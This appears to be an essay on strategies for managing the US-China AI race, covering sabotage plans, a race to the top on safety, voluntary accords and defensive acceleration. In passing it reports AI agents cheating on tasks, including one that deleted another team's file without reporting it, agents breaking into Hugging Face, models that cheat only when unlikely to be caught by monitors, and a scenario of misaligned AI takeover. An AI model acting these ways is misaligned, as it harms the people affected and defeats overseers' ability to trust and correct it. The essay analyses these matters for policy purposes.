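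In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer gwern asks people who want to beat China what the US would do if it built human-level AI a year or two earlier. If the US only watched while China caught up, it would have gained little from winning. Amodei's January answer is to use the time to build more carefully, but this helps only if the time is long enough, and it does nothing about the system that China builds afterwards. Anthropic's May paper describes a continuing contest with no finish line, so the US would have to keep its lead indefinitely. Other proposals call for stopping the rival by force.

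### Plan B in *AI 2040*

Sabotage can work faster than export controls. An attack can interrupt a training run immediately, but a country can keep using the chips it already has after a ban, so the ban mostly limits how much computing power it can add over the following years. Plan B in *AI 2040* is to widen the US lead through sabotage and then use that lead to work on safety.

The story that Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?* starts with the president announcing a US-led coalition. Countries that join and follow the rules will get access to frontier AI and a share of the benefits. "Nations that don't will become our adversaries," the president says. The government then merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the big American labs into a single project under the president's ultimate control.

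Other countries ask how they can check that the US is following its own rules, but the US has no satisfying answer because it will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The rivalry escalates from cyberattacks to physical sabotage as each side fears that the other will win. By 2031 the president is under pressure to choose between handing control to the AI systems and escalating towards war.

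Plan B therefore gains the US some time but leaves the problem it was meant to solve in place. The president still has to decide whether the AI is trustworthy, and the alternative to trusting it is now a war.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, compares two versions of Plan B. In the cyber-only version, the US attacks China's computer systems and supply chains. The "kinetic" version includes physical attacks. Lifland estimates how long the takeoff would last under each version, from the automation of coding to the first AI capable of taking over.

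| Plan | Estimated length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| D: race | About 1 year |
| C+: domestic regulation, no sabotage | About 1.5 years |
| B: cyber-only | About 2 years |
| B: kinetic | About 3 years |

By these estimates, cyber sabotage gains only about six months more than domestic regulation. Physical attacks add another year, so most of the extra time comes from the actions most likely to start a war. Lifland, who has little confidence in the precise numbers, gives Plan B only about an even chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover even with the extra time.

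The need for a coalition is another weak point. The US cannot cut off China's chip supply alone, because a single Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Plan B offers allies access to frontier AI in return for their help. But Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House was restricting access to frontier models for the EU and several European governments, which had just joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals. Allies who expect such treatment have less reason to give up sales to China.

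### A national project and mutual sabotage

MIRI's Technical Governance Team favours an internationally agreed halt, but it also describes a "US National Project", in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. This scenario clearly answers gwern's question, since the US would never let its rivals catch up.

Under Plan B, the US holds China back so that it can be careful before building superintelligence, whereas under the National Project it builds the most powerful AI as fast as it can and can slow down only once nobody is able to overtake it. The most dangerous part of the work therefore comes while the US is still in a hurry, and if the project loses control of its AI, the later slowdown never happens.

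China might also intervene before the project succeeds. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, agrees that a country with a large enough lead could interfere with its rivals' AI and turn the lead into military dominance. But it expects China to follow American progress closely and skillfully. A misaligned American superintelligence would be no better for China than American dominance, so China would have reason to act whether or not it believed the US could control its AI.

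In MIRI's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, both sides can interfere with each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang developed a similar idea in 2025 and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Since every state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI powers are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy.

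MAIM relies on the US and China each being able to sabotage the other's AI projects, whereas Plan B works only if American attacks succeed and Chinese ones mostly fail. If sabotage is as easy as MAIM's proponents say, China could attack the merged American project, which would be the most valuable target in the world. If countries can defend their data centres well, both the US and China could protect theirs, and Plan B would gain less time.

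### Whether the threat holds

Whether the threat of sabotage works depends on what a state stands to gain and lose. Suppose that, compared with holding back, a state gains *G* if it reaches superintelligence first and loses *C* if it is sabotaged, and that sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. A state that cares only about its average result will hold back if *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*G*, that is, if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *C*). If *G* is nine times *C*, rivals need more than a 90% chance of stopping the project.

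Nuclear deterrence can work with a much lower probability that the threat will be carried out, because the loss would be the destruction of the country. Under MAIM, the loss may be only some expensive buildings and a year or two of work. Rivals could increase the potential loss by threatening cities or armed forces, but this would bring back the danger of a major war.

Some objections to a related proposal also apply here. *AI 2040*'s Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the US and China build data centres where the other side can easily reach them, so that if either breaks their agreement, both lose their computing power. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the threat could fail because a government that hesitates for a few days might act too late. The country that broke the deal could also copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before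 the attack. The attacker would have to destroy the chip factories as well, or its rival could replace the lost machines.

Forethought also doubts that a country that is behind would want to carry out the threat. Destroying both sides' computing power would not put it ahead, so it would want to do this only if it believed that a fast takeoff was too dangerous for anyone. A new president might not believe this.

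The opposite danger is that someone attacks too soon. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, so a country that receives a warning can wait to find out whether it is real. A country with vulnerable data centres has a reason to act at once, before it loses them, so a false alarm could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

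Supporters of sabotage can reply that it need not look like war. A cyberattack that corrupts a training run kills nobody, and the victim might take it for an ordinary fault. But an attack mistaken for a fault is a poor deterrent, because a state can't learn to hold back unless it knows that it was attacked and why. *AI 2040* adds that militaries would prepare offensive options under any plan, including the one it proposes. That is a fair point, but preparing an attack is less provocative than carrying one out every few months.

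### A longer lead for whom

A longer lead over rivals also gives the people who control the leading AI a longer monopoly. According to the AI Futures Project, the small group in charge of an aligned AI would have the world's only superintelligences for some months. If the US widened its lead to two years, that group would have two years to seize power.

Plan B makes this worse by merging the competing American labs under the president. The merger stops the labs from racing each other and makes their secrets easier to guard, but it also removes companies that might have exposed or resisted an abuse of power.

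The peaceful version carries less of this danger. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, several American companies share the frontier. Anthropic argues that elected governments should be responsible for AI because an authoritarian government would use it for repression. This is a reason to want democracies to lead, but it would not reassure someone who fears that a president with the only superintelligence might stop holding elections. Export controls at least leave courts, legislatures and competing companies in place, and a government can adopt them without creating a national project.

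### Sabotage without the slowdown

*AI 2040* expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B. It says the plan, done well, might gain more time than Plan C but would still be much worse than a deal. It warns especially that a government could adopt the sabotage without the slowdown. The US would then face all the dangers of the current race, along with more concentrated power and an earlier conflict with China.

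People who want to beat China and people who want time for safety can both support attacks on Chinese AI. Only the second group wants the US to slow down afterwards, and each successful attack makes the lead more tempting to keep. The same split could affect export controls, as Anthropic's May paper suggests when it calls for a US lead but not for using it to slow down.

One remedy is for the US to slow its own developers by law before it tries to delay China. If it already had such a law, for example one imposing the limits on computing power or older models that the AI Futures Project proposes, any delay in China would let regulators keep those limits in place for longer. This order also tests whether a government wants the lead for safety, because a government that refuses to slow its own companies while it is ahead is unlikely to start after damaging its rival.

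Export controls are the easiest part of this path to combine with other plans. In September 2026 the AI Futures Project gave policymakers a short list of immediate steps towards its preferred deal, including enforcing the existing controls and tracking computing power. A government that knows where the advanced chips are can use that information to hold a rival back, and inspectors would need much the same information to verify an agreement. Sabotage is harder to combine with a deal, because a country whose data centres have just been attacked will be reluctant to show the attacker where the rest are.

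## Competition that raises safety standards

The plans above treat competition as a danger that a leader has to outrun or suppress. Anthropic has long argued that competition can also make AI safer, in what it calls a race to the top. The idea, as summarized in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, a sceptical essay on the forum LessWrong, is that a company can pressure other developers to be safe too by showing that a leading AI developer can prioritize safety and by making safety a selling point. According to the essay, Anthropic's chief technology officer regards starting such a race as core to the company's mission.

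Several pressures could raise safety standards without any foreign government's consent. Customers might prefer the safer product, researchers might prefer to work for the safer company, and insurers might charge the others more. A regulator who sees one company run a safety test and still make money also learns that a law requiring the test would not ruin the industry.

### When caution pays

The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows how large the reward for safety has to be. Suppose the players are two companies, and that customers and recruits leave a hasty company for a cautious one. This moves *r* points from the hasty company to the cautious one.

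| | Company B is cautious | Company B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1 + *r*, 4 − *r* |
| **Company A hurries** | 4 − *r*, 1 + *r* | 2, 2 |

If *r* is greater than 1, each company does better by being cautious, whatever the other does. A cautious company earns more than 2 against a hasty rival. It earns 3 against a cautious rival, and would earn less than 3 by hurrying. The prospect of losing customers is enough to keep both companies cautious, so no customers actually move.

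But customers can only react to what they see. If they notice haste with probability *q*, a hasty company expects to lose *qr* points, and caution is the better choice only if *qr* is greater than 1. If *r* is 2, customers would have to notice more than half the time.

### Where the mechanism can fail

Outsiders can see a published test result or a released model's behaviour, but they see little of what a company does with models it has not released. Customers cannot switch to a competitor over a model they don't know exists. In *AI 2027*, the model that endangers everyone works inside the company. Real companies also hold back powerful models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts that Claude Mythos was still unreleased when Anthropic revealed the model's hacking abilities.

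Someone also has to care enough to reward the safer practice. *Don't rely on a race to the top* acknowledges that this happens when a model is unreliable, because customers get upset and companies hurry to fix the problem. Once one company has a fix, the others come under pressure to find one too. In that case customers suffer the harm themselves, but they have much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the victim was a company outside the test, not a buyer of the model.

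Employees may care more about such risks than customers do, but management can ignore their warnings. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of the company's models, without effect.

The safety tax also has to be low. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in September 2026 that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If that were true of every safety measure, rivals would have little reason not to copy one another. It is roughly true of publishing test results but clearly false of slowing down. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from easing off, Axios reports. They want a slowdown to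 be possible but do not expect competition to produce one.

Finally, a rival can copy the appearance of a safety practice without the substance, for example by publishing a policy with the same headings as the leader's but weaker thresholds. If customers cannot tell the two policies apart, the more careful company spends more and gets nothing in return. Companies can also copy each other in lowering standards. When a leader relaxes a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, it becomes easier for others to do the same.

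### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of companies copying each other. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer makes further development or release conditional on tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, though no law required any of them to.

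Even then, companies were acting partly in response to governments. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* sets out the safety promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the US government in July 2023, before any of the frameworks appeared. When Apple joined a year later, there were 16 signatories, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks, and Meta and xAI did so early in 2025. Anthropic's example gave governments something specific to ask for, but the later companies were responding to governments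 as well as following a competitor.

Then, in 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass it and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects the way California carries out the law to matter for AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

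A large developer that publishes a framework in 2026 may only be obeying the law, so a framework published in 2024 is better evidence for the race to the top. The earlier frameworks probably also made the law easier to pass, because leading companies that already follow a rule have less to lose from it and cannot call it impossible. If so, competition started the practice, and the law spread it to companies that would not have copied it.

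*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, assesses whether companies kept the eight commitments of 2023 by scoring their public disclosures against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and scores varied widely although all the companies had agreed to the same list. The scores exclude good work that a company keeps private.

Anthropic is the company most associated with the race to the top, but it does not rely on that race for the most serious risks. By 2026 it was asking for more than published policies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency was the right approach while the risks were still unclear, but that AI now needs something like aviation regulation. Qualified outsiders would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated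 research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Amodei is encouraged that other companies have "come around" to positions Anthropic has held for years, but thinks these early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

### How often agents cheat

A December 2026 comparison shows more directly how far apart the companies' products are. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security startup Gray Swan, publishes independent safety test results for AI models. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. That benchmark covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still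 using and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX, which owns xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

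The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, so customer pressure had not brought the industry to a common standard by the end of 2026. This ought to be a favourable case for the race to the top, because customers suffer when an agent cheats on their work and so have a reason to choose one that doesn't.

The figures do not show whether the gap between the companies is narrowing, which would take results from the same test over several generations of models. They are also a poor way to rank the companies by how much they care about safety, because Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation than Gemini 4, and Flash models are built to be fast and cheap, so its high score could reflect its age, its size or less careful training.

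OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. This is some sign that the two companies are competing to make agents more reliable, but they may just use similar training methods.

A low cheating rate does not prove good alignment either, since a test counts only the cheating it detects. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor in its own study of cheating and treats the figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. A model that cheated only when it was unlikely to be caught would score well on such a test, and Kokotajlo worries about this kind of model.

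The tracker might still strengthen the mechanism. Most public safety data comes from developers, and a buyer who can compare 20 models on the same test is more likely to notice one that was built carelessly. Independent testing therefore raises *q*, but only for models that testers can use, which again excludes those that companies keep for internal research.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. According to Duball, the companies promised to adopt internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give overseers enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. They also accepted outside evaluation and said an independent committee of each company's board would review that company's progress.

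The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

It also had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims for the board committee to have met.

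These promises are specific, and outsiders will be able to check some of them, such as the promise to hire an auditor. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies are also supposed to monitor certain "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Semafor's coverage, points out that nobody has fully defined them. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so all six could meet the January deadline with different standards.

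Voluntary practice is turning into a shared domestic standard here, only partly through imitation. Companies that already had safety teams and outside testers had shown that both were affordable. The others signed on the same day, at the president's invitation, two months after OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, rather than adopting these practices one by one after losing customers. The task force has since added pressure. In October it told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

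This affects how long the standard will last. Practices that customers reward should survive a change of government, but a company that signed to please a president may lose interest if the president does. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the 2026 accord. A law would last longer, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. But Duball describes the accord as a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump opposes legislation.

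Lawsuits also put pressure on AI companies, and they don't depend on rivals copying each other or on new laws. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Liability makes a company pay for some of the harm it does to outsiders, whereas customers have little reason to hold it responsible for that harm. But courts can award damages only after the harm has happened, and nobody could collect them after a misaligned takeover.

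### Does a careful competitor speed up the race?

To show that safety is practical at the frontier, a company has to build some of the most capable models in the world. Critics say that another strong competitor makes everyone hurry. Anthropic heard this objection as early as 2023, when it published *Core Views on AI Safety*. One reader commented to ask what the purpose of releasing its model Claude was, and predicted that doing so would only increase "arms race dynamics".

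A much larger group made the same charge in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, says that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety reputation to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

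*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and Verdon can hardly agree on how fast AI should develop, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement that it has sped up the race.

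Anthropic justifies competing by arguing that others would build powerful AI anyway. Amodei makes this argument about authoritarian countries in the January essay. A researcher who resigned from the company in September said that colleagues apply it to American rivals: they are well aware of the dangers but still race because they think no other company would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). On regulation, Amodei can point to the state laws that Anthropic supported and to its proposal for mandatory testing, which would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. In June 2026, Anthropic also became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports.

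The argument that a company should lead because it is more responsible is hard for outsiders to test, since every company can say this about itself. If several do, each has a reason to hurry so that the others don't win. The argument would be more convincing if a company said in advance what it would do with a lead and at what point it would stop.

If a reputation for safety helps Anthropic raise money and hire people, as the accusation about branding implies, then the market rewards safety, or at least the appearance of it, and the race to the top needs such a reward. Anthropic's share offering raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, so its reputation for safety was not an obvious handicap, though investors may have been paying for fast-growing sales. The reputation could keep bringing in money after the company's safety practices have weakened. Independent audits and tests are the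 main way to keep the reputation accurate.

This path also conflicts with the plan to burn the lead. A race to the top needs close rivals, because a company with no serious competitor doesn't risk losing customers, but a leader that wants to pause needs its rivals to be far behind. A careful newcomer that cuts the leader's advantage from six months to one may improve everyone's testing while taking away most of the time the leader could have spent on alignment.

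### Whether it could reach China

Chinese developers can read published American safety frameworks and test results, and they can copy them without an international agreement. Some have already adopted parts of the practice. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests models for self-replication and for what happens when agents expand their own memory and tools without supervision, and it proposes safeguards. Western developers test for much the same dangers. But the laboratory is a research institute, so its work is weak evidence of what Chinese companies do before a release. Most of the leading companies had published no safety test results as of 2025.

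According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, open models from Z.ai and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were among the worst for cheating, as were open models from Nvidia. Two closed American models did even worse, so nationality alone does not explain the gap.

Commercial pressure could affect Chinese companies wherever they compete with American companies for customers. A business in Brazil or Germany that wants an agent it can trust has as much reason to avoid a Chinese model that cheats as an American model that does. This pressure would be weaker inside China, where the American companies hardly compete. It is also weaker for open models, since many users choose them for price and control, and anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

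Political pressure on a company in Hangzhou would have to come from Beijing, because the American courts, state laws and White House invitations that did much to spread safety practices in the US have little influence there. The Chinese government could impose similar rules for its own reasons, including fear of losing control of the technology, and it would see from American companies' experience which rules are not too burdensome.

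The safety practices most likely to spread from American to Chinese developers are those that cost little and make products better, such as training agents not to cheat and testing them before release. Chinese developers might adopt these practices without any agreement, and doing so would lower the risk from ordinary accidents and misuse. But neither a Chinese nor an American company close to automating AI research would have a similar commercial reason to slow down.

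## Defences that work without the rival's consent

A country can also protect itself against dangerous AI that someone else builds. It can patch its software or clean the air in its buildings without a rival's permission, and these defences work even if the rival never becomes more careful.

Defence limits the damage from a race more than it discourages racing. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, good defences would raise the payoff of 1 that a cautious country gets against a hasty one. They would probably also raise the payoff of 2 that each country gets when both hurry. If both payoffs rose equally, racing would do less harm but be just as tempting.

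### Buterin's defensive acceleration

The best-known version of this path is d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy. The idea builds on an older proposal, differential technology development, which is to promote technologies that favour defenders and discourage those that favour attackers.

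Buterin divides defence into four kinds. Physical defence includes protection against missiles, but he puts more weight on infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. Biological defence protects people from disease. Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Information defence deals with cases such as misinformation, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. One example he gives is Twitter's Community Notes, which shows corrections approved by users across the political spectrum.

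He also has a political reason for favouring defence. When attack is easy, people turn to a strong protector who may then stay in charge permanently, whereas a society that is easy to defend can manage with less central power. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it to remain a decentralized democracy, and contrasts it with the open Eurasian steppe. This makes d/acc very different from Plan B in *AI 2040*, which would put all the leading American AI under one president.

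Buterin's essay *d/acc* (2025) illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. Within a day of scientists identifying the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. At first most people do nothing, but filters and ventilation already slow the spread. As the outbreak continues, about 60% wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home after testing positive. The disease is gone in two months without a lockdown, even though many people ignore the advice.

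Someone still has to pay for the filters and testers. Clean air in an office also protects people the workers later meet, so the owner gets only part of the benefit and has too little reason to buy the equipment. Buterin has experimented with ways of funding such public goods. In one, people judge which of two projects contributed more to a result, and AI models extend these judgments to many more projects. He also suggests making the owners of computers and laboratories liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A legislature could pass such a law without foreign help, though it might most burden hospitals and small companies that cannot secure their machines.

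Some evidence suggests that strong defences are possible. Buterin points out that anyone who could hack into users' wallets could anonymously steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, yet most of it has not been stolen in over a decade. That record mostly predates AI that is good at finding software flaws. He also cites the recovery of the ozone layer to show that people can fix problems that technology causes, but that recovery depended on the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement.

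### Which steps of *AI 2027* could defences block?

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. It releases a dozen diseases that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) accepts the story's fast progress for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today. Yet in the story, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install lamps and air filters.

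The AI might also try to disable these defences before attacking, so Buterin considers hacking and persuasion too.

| Threat | Proposed defence | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases that spread unnoticed | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors that detect unknown viruses | Wide installation before the attack |
| Hacking of other countries' defences | AI that finds flaws before developers release their code | Defenders with capable AI |
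| Persuading people that they need no defences | A personal AI that checks claims for its user | AI that is loyal to its user |
| Drones | Local physical security | Local authorities that the leading AI does not control |

Buterin roughly estimates that better air might cut disease transmission by a factor of 4, immediate test results by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. In a population without immunity, each person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to about 1 or less, and the outbreak would die out.

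The result depends heavily on how widely people adopt the measures. Suppose each reaches only half of the situations in which people infect each other, and the three work independently. Clean air then leaves half of transmission unchanged and cuts the other half by three quarters, so the total falls to 62.5% of its old level, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The factors for testing and immunity fall to 1.5 and 1.2. Together, the three cut transmission by a factor of about 2.9, which would stop ordinary flu but not measles.

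Buterin does not expect people to win such a war comfortably. He thinks a high chance that any attack would partly fail may be enough to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose. This deterrent is weaker against a patient AI, which could wait until it was sure of winning.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts about defending against hacking. An AI that finds software flaws helps attackers if only they have it, but if everyone has it, developers can run it on their own code before release and fix what it finds. Some flaws would remain, such as those in unimportant software, but he thinks developers could remove them from the systems that keep people alive. He bases this partly on a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey compiled by an AI research tool. The trend assumes top-quality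 security techniques, so it is weak evidence about the old software in many power stations and hospitals.

To help people resist persuasion, Buterin wants them to have AI systems that run on their own devices and warn them about manipulation. An app in Taiwan already scans messages for scams and rumours. Getting such tools to everyone quickly would be very hard, so he suggests that protecting politicians, civil servants and key programmers might be enough at first.

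### A decentralized world in 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technology, tries to describe a d/acc world in detail in *AI Pathways*, written by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers with input from Buterin and others. *AI Pathways* also includes a scenario about "Tool AI", meaning controllable systems that assist people rather than act independently. Both scenarios run to 2035, and the institute presents them as starting points for criticism rather than as predictions.

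Much of the building in the d/acc scenario happens locally. Communities install solar panels in small grids that can disconnect from the main grid immediately if it fails. They store energy in batteries or as hydrogen, and AI software shifts demand between the central grid, community batteries and electric cars. Local container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture, so some food is available if long supply chains fail. Scientists divide their time between universities, open-source projects and commercial work, and use prediction markets to test their findings. This makes research less dependent on any one institution.

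In Foresight Institute's scenario, battery owners earn money by buying electricity when it is cheap, selling it when it is expensive and helping to stabilize the grid. This gives them a reason to maintain the batteries even when there is no emergency. If the batteries only provided emergency power, a town might stop funding them in a good year. The scenario also includes "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup while poorer ones remain exposed.

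A commenter on the launch post argued that batteries are still far too expensive for several days of storage and that growing food under artificial light wastes energy. Cheaper batteries could answer the first objection, but the second is harder to overcome.

Local power and food would help people survive an attack on the grid but would not stop an engineered disease or a misaligned AI. The Tool AI scenario addresses the risk from AI more directly, because developers limit how independently their systems can act. The Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) discusses how the two futures might be combined. A town can install batteries whatever other countries do, but limits on independent AI protect people fully only if foreign developers adopt them too.

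### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also want to rely on defence, but for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize production.

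Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, which gives society time to notice problems and respond. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They doubt such attempts can succeed for long. Relying on a few developers would also mean that one failure could affect everyone.

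"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the best place to stop misuse is often outside the AI model. A chatbot asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but email filters can still catch the fraud. The paper expects many of the same defences to work against misaligned AI, along with ordinary engineering controls such as monitoring a system and limiting its permissions.

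Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Buterin mainly on how much time there is to prepare defences. They expect slow adoption to provide that time, and they doubt the usual picture of a superintelligence that escapes human control. Buterin thinks superintelligence might arrive within years and wants a deliberate effort to get defences ready. He also worries more than they do that one company or government will use AI to dominate everyone else.

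Some AI systems can be dangerous before the public adopts them. In *AI 2027*, the dangerous model works inside the company that built it, which starts using it immediately. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so no customer had to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that being capable is not the same as being powerful. A system in a laboratory still has to get past other people's defences, and those people can use AI too.

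The argument that slow change gives defenders more time is stronger for a well-run bank than for a small hospital. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI are often also slow to install security updates, while attackers can try new tools without a committee's approval. Slow change therefore gives defenders more time only if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders.

### The defenders' time window

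Dangerous abilities usually appear first in one or a few models. If the developers restrict access, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before similar models become widely available, including to attackers.

Suppose defenders need *f* months to find the serious flaws, *r* months to write repairs and *u* months to get people to install them. If attackers get an equivalent model after *L* months, the defenders finish in time when *f* + *r* + *u* is less than *L*. AI can speed up finding and repairing flaws. Installation depends more on people, some of whom run equipment that they cannot easily update. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what the flaw was.

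A company can give defenders a head start without a treaty, because it decides who can use its model. Anthropic did this with Mythos, initially giving it to selected defenders instead of releasing it to everyone because of the model's hacking abilities.

How long such a window lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which developers cannot take back once people have downloaded them. The research group Epoch AI estimated how far these models lag in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Anthropic announced Mythos in the spring, so with a typical lag, open-weight models would reach similar abilities in the last months of 2026.

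Six months is a long time for fixing a web browser but a short time for replacing a power grid's control systems. The window could also be shorter than estimated if another company releases a closed model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, or if a government steals the restricted one. If Washington keeps frontier models from allied governments, as it was doing with several in Europe, defenders in those countries have less time to prepare than American defenders.

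In October 2026 the PHP programming language, which about 70% of websites use, provided a test under worse conditions. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and found two critical flaws, and PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

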